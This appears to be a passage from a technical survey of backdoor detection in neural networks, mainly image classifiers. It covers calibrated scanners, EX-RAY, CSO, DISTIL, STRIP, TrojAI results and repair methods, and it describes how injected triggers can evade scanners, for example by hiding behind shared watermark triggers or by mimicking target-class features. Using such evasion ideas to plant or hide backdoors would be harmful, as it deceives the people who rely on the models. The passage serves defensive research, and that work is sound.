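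*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test across network designs, covering 12 designs and four datasets. Its scanner compares the weights of a classifier's last layer with an average profile of clean models. With one configuration for all models, it flagged 6 of 210 clean ones. With a separate configuration for each dataset it flagged 4, and with one for each combination of dataset and design it flagged 2. Matching the configuration more closely to the model seems to reduce false alarms, but these counts are small, and the last version flagged 16 of all 382 clean models (4.2%). Yu and colleagues also found that the fixed thresholds of Neural Cleanse and two other scanners were no longer the best choice when the combination of dataset and design changed.

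In the same test, Yu and colleagues found that a scanner that draws a boundary around the scores of clean models flagged 59% of clean models. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, had reported lower false positive rates for this scanner than for earlier ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that their own clean models were more varied, because they trained each one from scratch with a different random starting point.

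The small reference set may also have contributed. Yu and colleagues configured the scanners with 160 clean models, or about nine for each of the 18 combinations they tested. If a boundary is the range of nine scores, a tenth clean model has a 20% chance of falling outside it. With four independent scores, the chance of falling outside at least one range is 59%. The exact match is a coincidence, because BARBIE calculates its boundary differently and widens it, but the example shows that a small reference set can easily produce such a rate.

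The reference models also have to match the scanned model's set of classes. The scanner that Arazzi and Nocera tested raised most of its false alarms on models with only ten classes, so a rate measured on a mixed reference set would be too low for those models and too high for the rest. The similarity between classes matters as well as their number. If none of the reference models has two classes as similar as the blue octagons from TrojAI, their scores can't be used to estimate how small a trigger such a pair allows.

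The effect of adversarial training is harder to predict, since the TrojAI evidence on whether it reduces or causes false alarms is mixed. Reese and colleagues report that the detectors from the two teams with good second-round results carried over only "a little" to the third-round models, which were the first to be adversarially trained. These detectors worked in different ways, so the result doesn't show how adversarial training would affect a simple threshold on trigger size.

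Matching on several characteristics leaves few reference models, even in a large collection. The second TrojAI round had 552 clean training models in 22 network designs, or about 25 per design, which is enough for a 5% level. But those models had from 5 to 25 classes, so a user who also matched the number of classes would have about one reference model left.

Someone who downloads many models of the same kind can instead compare them with one another, provided most of them are clean. Yu and colleagues added up to three backdoored models per combination to their clean ones and looked for outliers, without giving the scanner any models known to be clean. The scanner flagged at most one of the 382 clean models and, with three backdoored models per combination, found 51 of the 54 backdoored ones.

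### When the references share a shortcut

Suppose the watermarks described earlier give every classifier trained on ImageNet a 400-pixel trigger patch for "carton". If the scanner scores each model by its smallest trigger and the reference models were also trained on ImageNet, a new model with this patch will look normal. Calibration then removes the false alarm without anyone having to find the watermark.

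But the shared patch can also hide an attack. An attacker might inject a 600-pixel trigger for "goldfish", a class for which clean models need 2,000 pixels. The model's smallest trigger is still the 400-pixel patch for "carton", so its score doesn't change. The user could catch this by comparing each class with the same class in the reference models. But to keep the overall false positive rate at 5% over K classes, each comparison would need a significance level of 0.05/K, which takes at least 20K − 1 reference models, or 199 for ten classes and 19,999 for 1,000.

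A less demanding solution is to measure how unusual each class is compared with the references and use the most unusual class as the model's score. The scanner then ranks this score among those of clean models that were not used as references. Khilar did this with the words and word fragments that a language model reads, instead of classes. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so the scores mostly reflected the base model both had started from. In three backdoored models, the standardized scores ranked the trigger first every time, while the raw scores never did.

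Calibration can't prevent a false alarm caused by a shortcut that the reference models lack. For example, a vendor's photographs of cartons might have watermarks while the user's do not. Shadow models trained on the user's photographs would then need a much larger patch for "carton" than the vendor's clean model does, and a scanner based on trigger size would flag the vendor's model. The 5% guarantee doesn't apply, because the vendor's model and the shadow models are not exchangeable. The CBD experiments could not reveal this problem, since the shadow models and the tested models were trained on the same public datasets.

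### A repaired copy as the reference

A copy of the suspect model has the same network design, classes and training history, including any shortcuts. *Pick your Poison* uses such a copy, after an attempt to remove any backdoor from it, in a method called Calibrated Trigger Inversion. The method is meant to correct two faults in Neural Cleanse:

- Neural Cleanse treats a small mask as the sign of an attack, so an attacker can avoid detection with a trigger that changes much of the image, such as a reflection.
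- Its search can settle on a pattern that works almost perfectly but that nobody injected, such as the airplane-like pattern mentioned earlier. The paper attributes this to the universal perturbations that also fool clean models.

The method works like this:

1. The user copies the suspect and retrains the copy on a small set of trusted images. The retraining preserves accuracy and keeps the weights close to the original ones, but pushes the copy's internal features away from those of the suspect. Responses that the trusted images don't need, such as a backdoor, should disappear.
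2. For each class t, the search starts with a random pattern T the size of an image.
3. It adjusts T to minimize ℓ(f(x + T), t) + ℓ(f*(x + T), y), where f is the suspect, f* is the repaired copy and y is the correct label of image x. The search therefore favors patterns that fool the suspect but not the copy.
4. It tests the pattern on other images and calculates a difference in success rates between the two models. The largest difference over all classes is the model's score.

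A pattern that works on 98% of images in the suspect model and 5% in the copy would score 93 percentage points. A natural trigger that works on 90% of images in both models would score zero, no matter how small the trigger is.

The final step of the printed algorithm instead subtracts the share of images that the copy labels correctly, which would reverse the ranking. The injected trigger would score close to zero if the copy labeled nearly all the images correctly, while the natural one would score at least 80. The formula is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the purpose of the method.

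In tests with two kinds of patch attack, the method separated backdoored models from clean ones better than Neural Cleanse did, regardless of how many training images were poisoned. With five poisoned images on CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the method's AUC was only 0.56. With 20 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and the AUC was 0.80. Across six attacks, including reflections and warping, the AUC was 0.65–0.76 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55–1.00 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures are less certain because the researchers trained only three models per setting in the patch tests. Even at an AUC of 0.76, a random clean model scores higher than a random backdoored one about a quarter of the time.

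The repaired copy shows how the suspect model might behave without a backdoor, but not how large a difference between the two is normal for a clean model. The paper doesn't give a threshold or a false positive rate, so a user would still have to repair and score a collection of clean models to set a threshold. The method also assumes that natural triggers survive the repair, which the paper does not test separately. If the repair weakened a natural trigger, the difference in success rates would make the trigger look injected.

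### Detectors trained on labeled models

If a user also has models known to be backdoored, a program can learn to distinguish them from clean ones. Zhang and colleagues describe one such program, MNTD, as a meta-classifier, a classifier that takes models as inputs. It learns from clean and backdoored shadow models. The TrojAI training sets served a similar purpose, and the SRI team's scanner raised far fewer false alarms with a trained classifier than with a simple rule.

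Such a detector may learn features specific to its example models rather than features common to backdoors. When Xiang and colleagues tested MNTD with a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it detected 75–100% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models but only 0–20% of those trained on German traffic signs or house numbers. With a threshold chosen the same way, the LDP detected 55–100% of the backdoored models across all three datasets. The LDP is a single number, so setting its threshold takes far fewer example models than training a classifier on many features.

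In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues looked for overfitting by running fourth-round detectors on the public training models and on two hidden sets (test and holdout). Three early submissions from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. Detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden sets, but they did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, which suggests that the teams had not tuned them to the test set through repeated submissions.

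Reese and colleagues also ran detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on models from the other two rounds. None of the third-round detectors did well on fourth-round models. Detectors from the Arm and UC San Diego team did well on the third round but poorly on the other two. The SRI team's fourth-round detectors did well on that round but poorly on the earlier ones. The Purdue and Rutgers team did best. Its fourth-round detectors worked well on the second and fourth rounds and reasonably well on the third.

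These comparisons use cross-entropy, which penalizes a detector heavily for being confident and wrong. A detector could rank the new models correctly and still get a poor score because all its probabilities had shifted upward. In that case, a few dozen clean models from the new round would be enough to reset the threshold, but no threshold would help if the detector ranked the models poorly. Reporting the AUC for each combination of rounds would distinguish the two cases.

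## Telling a natural trigger from an injected one

Calibration can reduce false alarms, but a calibrated scanner still classifies a trigger by one number, such as its size. If a natural trigger and an injected one are equally small, it classifies them the same way. Other methods examine what the trigger is made of, or change the search so that it avoids natural triggers. Most of these methods assume that an injected trigger works without using the target class's own features.

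The simplest check still uses trigger size, but compares it in both directions between two classes. If the classes are naturally similar, a small trigger is usually enough in either direction. If an attacker trained the model to send class a to class b, the trigger from b to a should be much larger, because the attack didn't make that direction easier. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) uses this check to decide which class pairs to search further, favoring those whose two triggers differ greatly in size.

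Measurements by Liu and colleagues on two CIFAR-10 models partly support this. In the clean model, the smallest trigger, which turned cats into dogs, had a size of 24, and the reverse trigger had a size of 33. In the backdoored model, the trigger for the attacked pair, automobile to airplane, had a size of 21, against 48 for the reverse. But the same model had a trigger of size 23 for frog to bird and 54 for bird to frog, although nobody had attacked that pair. The clean model whose class distances appeared earlier also had unequal distances between frogs and birds in the two directions, so such a difference is weak evidence of an attack.

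### Comparing internal features

EX-RAY, the filter that Liu and colleagues developed to remove false alarms, takes a trigger found by a scanner such as ABS and checks whether the trigger changes the same internal features that distinguish the source class from the target class. If so, the trigger is probably natural.

The features in question are feature maps. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of these maps, one per filter, and each map records where in the picture its filter responds. Let A(x) be the maps that image x produces at a chosen layer, and let B be the rest of the network, so that the classifier is f(x) = B(A(x)). A mask u holds one number between 0 and 1 for each map. For a source image x_s and a target image x_t, the mask has to meet two conditions:

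B((1 − u) ⊙ A(x_s) + u ⊙ A(x_t)) = target class

B((1 − u) ⊙ A(x_t) + u ⊙ A(x_s)) = source class

The two images exchange a map entirely where u is 1, keep their own where u is 0, and mix the two at values in between. Exchanging the selected maps must therefore swap both images' labels.

EX-RAY looks for the smallest such mask. It starts with every entry at 1, since exchanging all the maps always swaps the labels, and then reduces the sum of the entries. The penalty for each condition is heavy while that condition fails and light once it holds. Because m images per class would give m² pairs, EX-RAY pairs the images at random and uses each image once.

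The program computes two masks. The mask u₁ separates clean source images from clean target images. The mask u₂ separates clean source images from the same images with the trigger stamped on them. The trigger counts as natural if

Σ min(u₁, u₂) > β · min(Σ u₁, Σ u₂),

where β is normally 0.8. The left side measures how much the masks overlap, and the right side is 80% of the smaller mask.

In an invented example, a layer has five maps and u₁ is (1, 0, 0.5, 1, 0), which sums to 2.5. If u₂ is (1, 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4), the overlap is 2.3, which exceeds the required 2.0, so the program treats the trigger as natural. If u₂ is (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 1), the overlap is 0.5, and the program treats the trigger as injected.

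The two masks can differ even for a natural trigger, because the search may settle in a local optimum or have too few images. EX-RAY therefore also swaps the masks, using u₂ to exchange maps between clean source and target images, and u₁ to exchange maps between clean and stamped source images. If more than 80% of the images get the intended label in all four directions, the trigger also counts as natural. EX-RAY reports a model as clean if every trigger the scanner found in it is natural.

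EX-RAY correctly dismissed the trigger for the two blue octagons in clean model 123 because the masks had much in common. Model 7, from the same TrojAI round, had a purple polygon as its injected trigger, and its masks had little in common.

The search needs to copy maps in both directions between source and target images, because some triggers only hide features of the source class. For these triggers, a one-sided search, which requires only that maps copied from target images change the class of source images, can pick different maps for the trigger and for the class difference, even though the trigger is natural. In clean model 18 from the third round, the two one-sided masks had only one entry in common. The two-sided masks shared many, because copying maps from source images back into target images also identifies the features that the source class depends on.

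### Results after filtering

Liu and colleagues applied EX-RAY to the false alarms described earlier. In the second-round polygon test, it cut the clean models that ABS flagged from 218 to 19, but the backdoored models flagged also fell, from 254 to 198. With Neural Cleanse, false alarms fell from 332 to 73 and correct detections from 180 to 127. The table shows the results after filtering, using 276 as the number of backdoored models in the Neural Cleanse test, as before.

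| Models | Scanner and search | Clean models still flagged | False alarms removed | Backdoored models still flagged | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | ABS, polygons | 19 of 552 (3%) | 91% | 198 of 276 (72%) | 22% |
| TrojAI round 2 | ABS, filters | 32 of 552 (6%) | 89% | 204 of 276 (74%) | 22% |
| TrojAI round 2 | Neural Cleanse, polygons | 73 of 552 (13%) | 78% | 127 of 276 (46%) | 29% |
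| TrojAI round 3 | ABS, polygons | 46 of 504 (9%) | 78% | 200 of 252 (79%) | 15% |
| TrojAI round 3 | ABS, filters | 39 of 504 (8%) | 88% | 149 of 252 (59%) | 30% |
| TrojAI round 4 | ABS, polygons | 53 of 504 (11%) | 85% | 105 of 143 (73%) | 23% |
| TrojAI round 4 | ABS, filters | 46 of 504 (9%) | 88% | 242 of 361 (67%) | 27% |
| ImageNet | ABS, patches | 0 of 17 | 100% | 7 of 7 | 0% |

By the earlier calculation, ABS probably flagged about 14 of the 254 backdoored models in the second-round polygon test only because they also had a natural trigger. A perfect filter would have dropped those detections too. That leaves about 42 lost detections in which EX-RAY apparently mistook an injected trigger for a natural one.

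The filter changes Neural Cleanse's verdicts more. Before filtering, Neural Cleanse flagged 65% of the backdoored models and 60% of the clean ones, so a flag said almost nothing about whether a model was backdoored. After filtering, it flagged 46% and 13%. If natural triggers pass the filter equally often in both groups, Neural Cleanse must have found the injected trigger in at least a third of the backdoored models. The unfiltered rates had suggested only one in eight, but that estimate assumed that Neural Cleanse finds natural and injected triggers independently, which now looks wrong.

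EX-RAY adds little to a scanner that already raises few false alarms. When added to the SRI team's scanner with its trained classifier, it reduced the false alarms from 17 to 9 of 158 clean models and lost one of 120 detections. EX-RAY can't recover a backdoor that the scanner missed, so Liu and colleagues recommend tuning the scanner to miss as few backdoors as possible and using EX-RAY to remove the false alarms.

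ABS with EX-RAY was also submitted to the TrojAI program after tuning on the public training models. On the hidden test models, its AUC was 0.892 in the second round, 0.900 in the third and 0.902 in the fourth, where ABS alone had scored only 0.549.

### Simpler ways to compare features

A simpler filter, which measures how far the feature maps of stamped images are from those of real target images, would fail on the two example models. It relies on a natural trigger giving a smaller distance than an injected one, but the distance was 0.74 for the natural trigger and 0.59 for the injected one. The distance counts every map equally, including those that make no difference to the label.

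Attribution methods estimate how much each neuron contributes to a prediction, so the comparison can be limited to the most important 10%. With DeepLIFT, one such method, the distances were 0.22 and 0.21, again too close to be useful. Liu and colleagues explain that these methods find features that matter for one class, whereas EX-RAY finds features that separate two classes. In model 123, for instance, the blue color of an octagon may matter a great deal for recognizing either sign without helping to tell them apart.

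They compared eight alternatives on the same models. These are the results for polygon triggers in the second round:

| Filter applied to ABS | Clean models still flagged (of 552) | Backdoored models still flagged (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 218 | 254 |
| Distance between feature maps | 93 | 188 |
| Random forest trained on distances and class scores | 76 | 192 |
| Network Dissection (attribution) | 58 | 180 |
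| Integrated gradients (attribution) | 29 | 172 |
| Occlusion (attribution) | 24 | 173 |
| DeepLIFT (attribution) | 11 | 152 |
| EX-RAY, only copying target features into source images | 19 | 157 |
| EX-RAY, only copying source features into target images | 4 | 134 |
| EX-RAY, both directions | 19 | 198 |

The fairest comparison is between filters with the same number of false alarms. When both versions of EX-RAY produced 19 false alarms, the full version kept 41 more correct detections than the version that only copies target features, so the second condition is useful. EX-RAY's advantage over attribution was sometimes small. For second-round filter triggers, it classified 87.4% of models correctly, compared with 86.9% for DeepLIFT. Liu and colleagues had set the threshold for most of the attribution baselines at the point of best separation, which favors them.

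The choice of layer affects the results as much as the choice of method. EX-RAY normally uses the second-to-last convolutional layer. In the same polygon test, using a middle layer left 54 false alarms and 215 correct detections, while using the last convolutional layer left 6 and 141. The limit on trigger size matters less than it did without the filter. Raising it from 900 to 1,600 pixels increased false alarms only from 19 to 46 and correct detections from 198 to 210.

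### Two kinds of mistake

Liu and colleagues examined one error of each kind. The false alarm came from a clean model with two traffic signs that looked alike, even in their central symbols. Almost any small disturbance was enough to change the model's prediction from one sign to the other, so ABS found a pattern that resembled neither symbol. Because this pattern had little in common with the features that separate the signs, EX-RAY treated it as injected. EX-RAY therefore works on similar classes only when the trigger has to imitate or hide a real difference between them.

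A badly angled decision boundary could cause the same mistake, since the patterns that push images across it often have no recognizable features. EX-RAY cleared all seven clean ImageNet models that ABS had flagged, but seven models are too few to show how it handles such patterns.

The missed attack involved two signs that differed mainly in their borders, one red and the other white. The injected trigger was a red polygon. Adding it changed many of the same features as changing the border, so EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural and the model as clean.

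The red polygon was a coincidence, but an attacker who knows about the filter can try to produce the same effect. Liu and colleagues tested an attack in which training also pushes the internal features of stamped images toward those of the target class. ABS with EX-RAY still caught the backdoored model at every attack setting that left the model usable. But the false positive rate on 20 clean models rose from zero under the weakest attack to 20% under stronger ones and 65% under the strongest. The attack can't change the clean models, so the researchers presumably loosened the filter to keep catching the backdoored one. The strongest attack also lowered the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%, which a buyer might notice.

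### Penalizing the target's own features

EX-RAY sorts triggers after a scanner has found them. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) instead changes the search. Its method, CSO, penalizes a pattern for using the target class's own features. With that penalty, the search should find little in an untouched class but should still find a working trigger in an attacked one.

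They motivate this with a linear classifier, which computes the score of class k for an input y as w_k · y. For some such classifiers, the weight vector w_k is a weighted sum of the class's own training images. For the attacker's target class t, the sum also includes a stamped image b from another class. Now consider a scanner that looks for the highest score any input of length 1 can reach. The answer is the length of w_k, which can be large for a clean class with strong features. If the input must also be perpendicular to every clean training image of the class, the highest score becomes

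- 0 for every untouched class, because w_k consists entirely of the class's own images;
- the length of the part of b's contribution that is perpendicular to the clean images, for the target class.

Suppose an untouched class has the weights (3, 4, 0), the attacked class has (2, 1, 1.5), and the clean images of both classes have a zero in the third position. Without the restriction, the highest scores are 5 for the untouched class and about 2.7 for the attacked class, so the untouched class looks more suspicious. The restriction changes these scores to 0 and 1.5, so the attacked class looks more suspicious.

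Deep networks aren't linear, so Yang and colleagues apply the idea to internal features and use a penalty instead of a strict rule. From about ten clean images per class, they learn a mask that keeps the features the network needs to recognize that class. During the search, they measure the cosine similarity between the features of the candidate images and the masked features of real target images. This similarity is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The penalty applies only when the similarity is positive.

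They added the penalty to Neural Cleanse, to PT-RED and to MMBD. PT-RED is the search for faint pixel changes whose p-value test appeared earlier. MMBD looks for any input that makes one class's score exceed all the others by the widest margin, and flags a class whose margin is unusually large. The researchers ran each scanner five times on each of ten clean models per dataset. The table shows how often it reported a backdoor:

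| Dataset | Neural Cleanse, without and with CSO | PT-RED, without and with CSO | MMBD, without and with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28%, 30% | 38%, 28% | 14%, 4% |
| German signs | 38%, 26% | 58%, 34% | 24%, 14% |
| TinyImageNet (40 classes) | 90%, 72% | 0%, 0% | 22%, 12% |

MMBD improved by ten points on every dataset, while Neural Cleanse did not improve on CIFAR-10 and still flagged most clean TinyImageNet models, possibly because Neural Cleanse's anomaly index depends only on relative trigger sizes. If the penalty makes the triggers of all untouched classes 50% larger, their indexes stay the same and any outlier remains an outlier. The percentages are rough because five runs on the same model are not independent. A rate of 4% means two runs out of 50, and both could involve the same model.

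PT-RED's 38% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with its designers' earlier test, in which the p-value produced no false alarms on 25 clean models. The two tests used different networks and search conditions, and the discrepancy is another sign that a false positive rate measured in one laboratory may not hold in another.

The penalty also improved detection. For a small patch aimed at a single source class, MMBD identified the backdoor and its target class in 66% of runs without CSO and 96% with it. When the attackers also stamped the patch on other classes and left their labels correct, as the TrojAI builders did, the rates were 40% and 70%. The method needs a few clean images. With one image per class, MMBD with CSO raised false alarms in 30% of runs on clean CIFAR-10 models, compared with 8% with five images and none with 100.

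### Two opposite views of what to avoid

In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) also try to keep the search away from class features. They blame Neural Cleanse's failures on its random starting point, from which the search may drift toward features such as an airplane's wings. Their scanner starts from a universal adversarial perturbation aimed at the class being tested and trims it to the pixels that matter most. If that class has a backdoor, the perturbation should exploit the attacker's shortcut and therefore be small. In one example, the trimmed pattern had a size of 4.49 for the attacked class and an average of 53.76 for the others.

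Neither the scanner nor Neural Cleanse flagged any of 50 clean ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 or any of 15 clean VGG-16 models, so the experiment can't show that the new starting point reduces false alarms. Detection did improve, from 93 to 98 of 100 backdoored ResNet-18 models. Neural Cleanse may have done unusually well on the clean models because Xu and colleagues ran its search with the entire training set, which makes overfitted patterns much less likely.

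Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, who presented the scanner *DISTIL* in 2025, make nearly the opposite diagnosis. They argue that adversarial perturbations are the main contaminant in trigger searches, because a search over individual pixels easily finds noise that fools clean and backdoored models alike. They instead search with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic picture over many small steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient steers the picture toward the target class and away from the source class. DISTIL also adds random noise to the classifier's input so that fragile patterns stop working. It then adds the finished picture to other source images and measures how far the predictions shift toward the target. The largest shift over all class pairs is the classifier's score.

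If the classifier steers a generator of realistic pictures toward "deer", the generator might well produce antlers, which Universal Soldier is designed to avoid. Mirzaei and colleagues expect clean models to respond much less strongly to such natural shortcuts than backdoored models do to a learned trigger. The average success rates reported earlier are consistent with this, though some natural patches succeed almost as often as injected ones.

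DISTIL's published results don't show how often it flags clean models, because they include only overall accuracy. In the eleventh TrojAI round, its accuracy was 80.4%. If half of the tested models were clean, as in that round's test set, its false positive rate could be anything from zero to 39%. In six TrojAI rounds, DISTIL was right on 78–85% of models, against 53–75% for Neural Cleanse, but the K-Arm scanner did better than DISTIL in three of the six. Replacing the diffusion model with an ordinary search over pixels lowered DISTIL's accuracy by 9 to 24 points, while leaving out the added noise lowered it by only 1 to 4 points.

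### Natural triggers on incoming images

Some defenses inspect each incoming image instead of the model. STRIP, one of the best known, blends the image with many clean ones and records the predicted labels. Blending changes the predicted label of an ordinary image in most cases, so the predictions vary. A strong injected trigger keeps producing the target class whatever image it is blended with, so the predictions barely change. STRIP measures this variation as entropy and rejects images whose entropy is unusually low.

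Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on natural triggers in their 20 clean ImageNet models. They used 1,000 clean and 1,000 stamped images and set the threshold to reject 1% of the clean ones. STRIP missed fewer than 20% of the stamped images on only three models for universal patches, one model for class-pair patches, and no models for triggers that change an image's color or style.

STRIP, a defense that blends other photographs into an image, couldn't separate images with natural triggers from clean ones. The proposed explanation is that an injected trigger adds something foreign, such as a colored square, while a natural trigger consists of features the model learned from ordinary photographs. Blending mixes these features with similar ones, so they lose their effect. Activation Clustering, which looks for two separate groups among the internal features of images with the same label, also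 failed to separate the two kinds of image.

Differences in trigger strength may explain part of the STRIP result. Blending weakens everything in the image, and natural triggers are usually weaker than injected ones to begin with. Comparing natural and injected triggers with equal success rates would show how much of the result is due to strength.

A scanner could in principle use STRIP's failure to tell natural triggers from injected ones, by stamping a recovered trigger on clean images and checking whether it survives blending. But the natural patches on three of the 20 models would mostly have survived, so the scanner would have labeled them injected.

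### Triggers built from natural features

EX-RAY and CSO both depend on injected triggers not using the target class's own features. Yang and colleagues tested this in backdoored CIFAR-10 models, using the cosine similarity from their penalty. The table shows how similar the features of three sets of images were to those of real target images in the last convolutional layer.

| Attack | Source images without the trigger | Source images with the trigger | Other images of the target class |
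|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Single pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Slight warping | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Reduced number of colors | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The premise holds well for the triggers that patch scanners look for, because a patch changes the label without making the features more like those of the target class. It holds poorly for the last two attacks, whose triggers moved the features most of the way toward the target class. MMBD with CSO detected the last of these in only 36% of runs at a low level of poisoning.

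Injected triggers can look natural under this premise. Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on the three large-trigger attacks for which ABS had flagged nearly every clean model. In the composite attack, a car and an airplane together make the model predict "bird". The recovered trigger had wheels, which are natural features but not features of a bird, so EX-RAY correctly kept the alarm. It dismissed most of the natural triggers, such as doglike patterns for the class "dog".

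| Attack | Clean models flagged, before and after EX-RAY | Backdoored models flagged, before and after EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 20 and 4 of 20 | 5 and 5 of 5 |
| Reflection | 17 and 3 of 20 | 5 and 5 of 5 |
| Hidden trigger | 16 and 3 of 17 | 6 and 5 of 6 |

*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the EX-RAY paper, reports similar results for two subtler attacks. ABS with EX-RAY was right on 82.5% of models in tests with warping triggers and 87.5% in tests with patterns that vary from image to image. The second figure is better than the similarity scores above would suggest. EX-RAY compares the features that separate two particular classes, and a trigger can resemble the target class overall but use different features from those.

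A trigger taken from the target class is a harder test. Yang and colleagues blended pieces of a dog's face into pictures of other classes and labeled the results "dog". At the strongest blend, the features of the stamped images were nearly as similar to those of real dogs (0.64) as the features of real dogs were to one another (0.67). MMBD with CSO still identified the attack in 90% of runs. All the pieces came from one face, so the model may have learned details specific to that picture, which CSO's penalty would not suppress.

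Narcissus was much harder to detect. This attack leaves every label correct and adds a faint pattern designed to strengthen the model's association with the target class. MMBD detected it in 16% of runs without CSO and 56% with CSO.

Natural triggers can violate the premise in the opposite direction, by using features that the user's clean images lack. Both EX-RAY and CSO learn what belongs to a class from those images. In the earlier example of the vendor whose carton photographs have watermarks, EX-RAY would probably classify a watermark trigger in the vendor's clean model as injected, and CSO would probably not penalize it.

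## Whether natural triggers can be removed

A user who can't tell where a trigger came from can still try to remove it, and the result might give a clue to its origin. Liu and colleagues expect natural triggers to be harder to remove. They argue that an injected trigger lies outside the ordinary data, so further training on ordinary or adversarial examples can cancel the model's response to it. A natural trigger may come from a real ambiguity between classes, such as cats and dogs, which further training can hardly remove, or from a bias in the dataset, which requires better data to fix.

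### Unlearning a trigger in ten models

Liu and colleagues tested whether natural triggers can be removed from five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models, using a repair method called unlearning. The method stamps the recovered trigger on images of the source class, keeps their correct labels and trains the model further on them. It repeats this within a limit on how much accuracy the model may lose. All ten models had the same repair budget. After the repair, they searched for triggers again and compared the triggers' sizes.

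| | Clean models, natural trigger | Backdoored models, injected trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average trigger size before repair | 25.8 | 19 |
| Average trigger size after repair | 60.2 | 97 |
| Average accuracy before repair | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Average accuracy after repair | 85.9% | 85.4% |

The injected triggers became about five times as large and the natural ones 2.3 times as large. The clean models also lost more accuracy than the backdoored ones, 2.8 percentage points against 1.0. This fits the prediction, but the experiment used only five models of each kind, and the averages don't show whether the two groups overlapped. Liu and colleagues also warn that size may not be a suitable measure of repair for triggers made of large objects, and they describe the experiment as a source of initial insights.

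In the two CIFAR-10 models whose class-pair triggers appeared earlier, the repair enlarged the attacker's trigger more than a natural one. In the clean model, the natural trigger from cat to dog grew from 24 to 59 and was still one of the smallest. In the backdoored model, the attacker's trigger from automobile to airplane grew from 21 to 106, above the average of 95 for all pairs.

Before the repair, all nine other classes in the backdoored model had small triggers for "airplane", with sizes from 21 to 40, probably because the attack had spread beyond automobiles. After the repair, eight of these triggers had sizes between 92 and 119, but the ship-to-airplane trigger had grown only from 21 to 50 and was now the smallest in the model. This trigger was also unusually small in the clean model, at 29, while the other eight classes needed triggers of 53 to 79. The repair seems to have removed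 what the attacker added but left much of what ships and airplanes have in common.

### Repairs designed for injected triggers

Fine-pruning, another repair method, assumes that a backdoor relies on neurons that ordinary images leave mostly inactive. It runs clean images through the model, deletes the least active neurons and briefly trains the rest on clean images. This deletes few of the neurons that a natural trigger relies on, because the trigger uses features that the model learned from ordinary images. Deleting those neurons would also damage the model's normal predictions.

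Tao and colleagues applied fine-pruning to the CIFAR-10 models in their survey, keeping accuracy loss below 2%, and then searched the pruned models for new triggers. Patches worked as well as before. Style changes were slightly less effective, with a larger drop in one VGG19 model that had been less vulnerable to begin with.

They report similar results, without figures, for ANP, which deletes neurons whose weights are unusually sensitive, and NAD, which retrains the model using a teacher network. In *DECK*, Tao and colleagues built a whole-image trigger that worked against an ordinary ResNet20 on about 80% of images. After repair with ANP, NAD or Neural Cleanse's own method, such triggers still worked on more than 40%. These repairs may therefore weaken some natural triggers considerably without removing them.

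### Changing the training

NONE, the training method that Wang and colleagues designed to break up flat regions, works during training instead of afterward. It repeats four steps:

1. It trains the network for a while and records each neuron's value, before the activation function, for every training image.
2. It marks a neuron as suspicious if its value is positive for nearly all images, with a threshold of about 95%, since such a neuron is nearly linear.
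3. For each suspicious neuron, it splits the images into a group with low values and a group with high values. If the low group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, it discards any image in the high group whose value v satisfies |v − μ|/σ ≥ λ, where λ is a chosen limit.
4. It resets the suspicious neurons to fresh starting values and continues training on the remaining images.

NONE lowered the average ASR of injected triggers from 93.34% to 1.91%. Wang and colleagues describe this as 54.83 times lower, although dividing the two averages gives about 49. For natural triggers on four networks, NONE lowered the average from about 71.5% to 40.8%, which is 1.75 times lower.

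The third step is one likely reason for the difference. Poisoned images are a separate group, and on CIFAR-10 the method found nearly all of them. A clean dataset has no such group, so if many photographs of a class contain a strong feature, the method can't discard them all without losing much of the class.

Wang and colleagues also tested natural triggers against methods designed for poisoned data. Activation Clustering, described earlier, can filter the training set. ABL relies on networks learning poisoned images faster than ordinary ones, and DBD splits training into three stages so that the network learns features before it is trained on labels.

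| Method | Average ASR, injected triggers | Average ASR, natural triggers |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93% | 80% |
| NAD | 34% | 80% |
| Activation Clustering | 45% | 77% |
| ABL | 69% | 79% |
| DBD | 1–2% | 78% |
| NONE | 2% | 33% |

The natural triggers in this comparison come from two CIFAR-10 networks. The injected ones come from a wider range of networks and datasets, except for DBD, which was tested against six attacks on CIFAR-10. Even so, DBD nearly eliminated injected triggers but had almost no effect on natural ones.

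Part of the contrast probably comes from how researchers measure success. To test a repair against an injected trigger, they stamp the attacker's pattern on images and count how many the model still assigns to the target class. A natural trigger has no known original pattern, so they have to search for one, and a search after the repair can find any pattern that still works. Removing one known pattern is easier than removing every effective pattern of a given size. The same search might also find strong natural triggers in a backdoored model after a successful repair. The unlearning experiment made a fairer comparison because it measured both kinds of trigger with a new search, but it covered only ten models.

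### Hardening a model against new triggers

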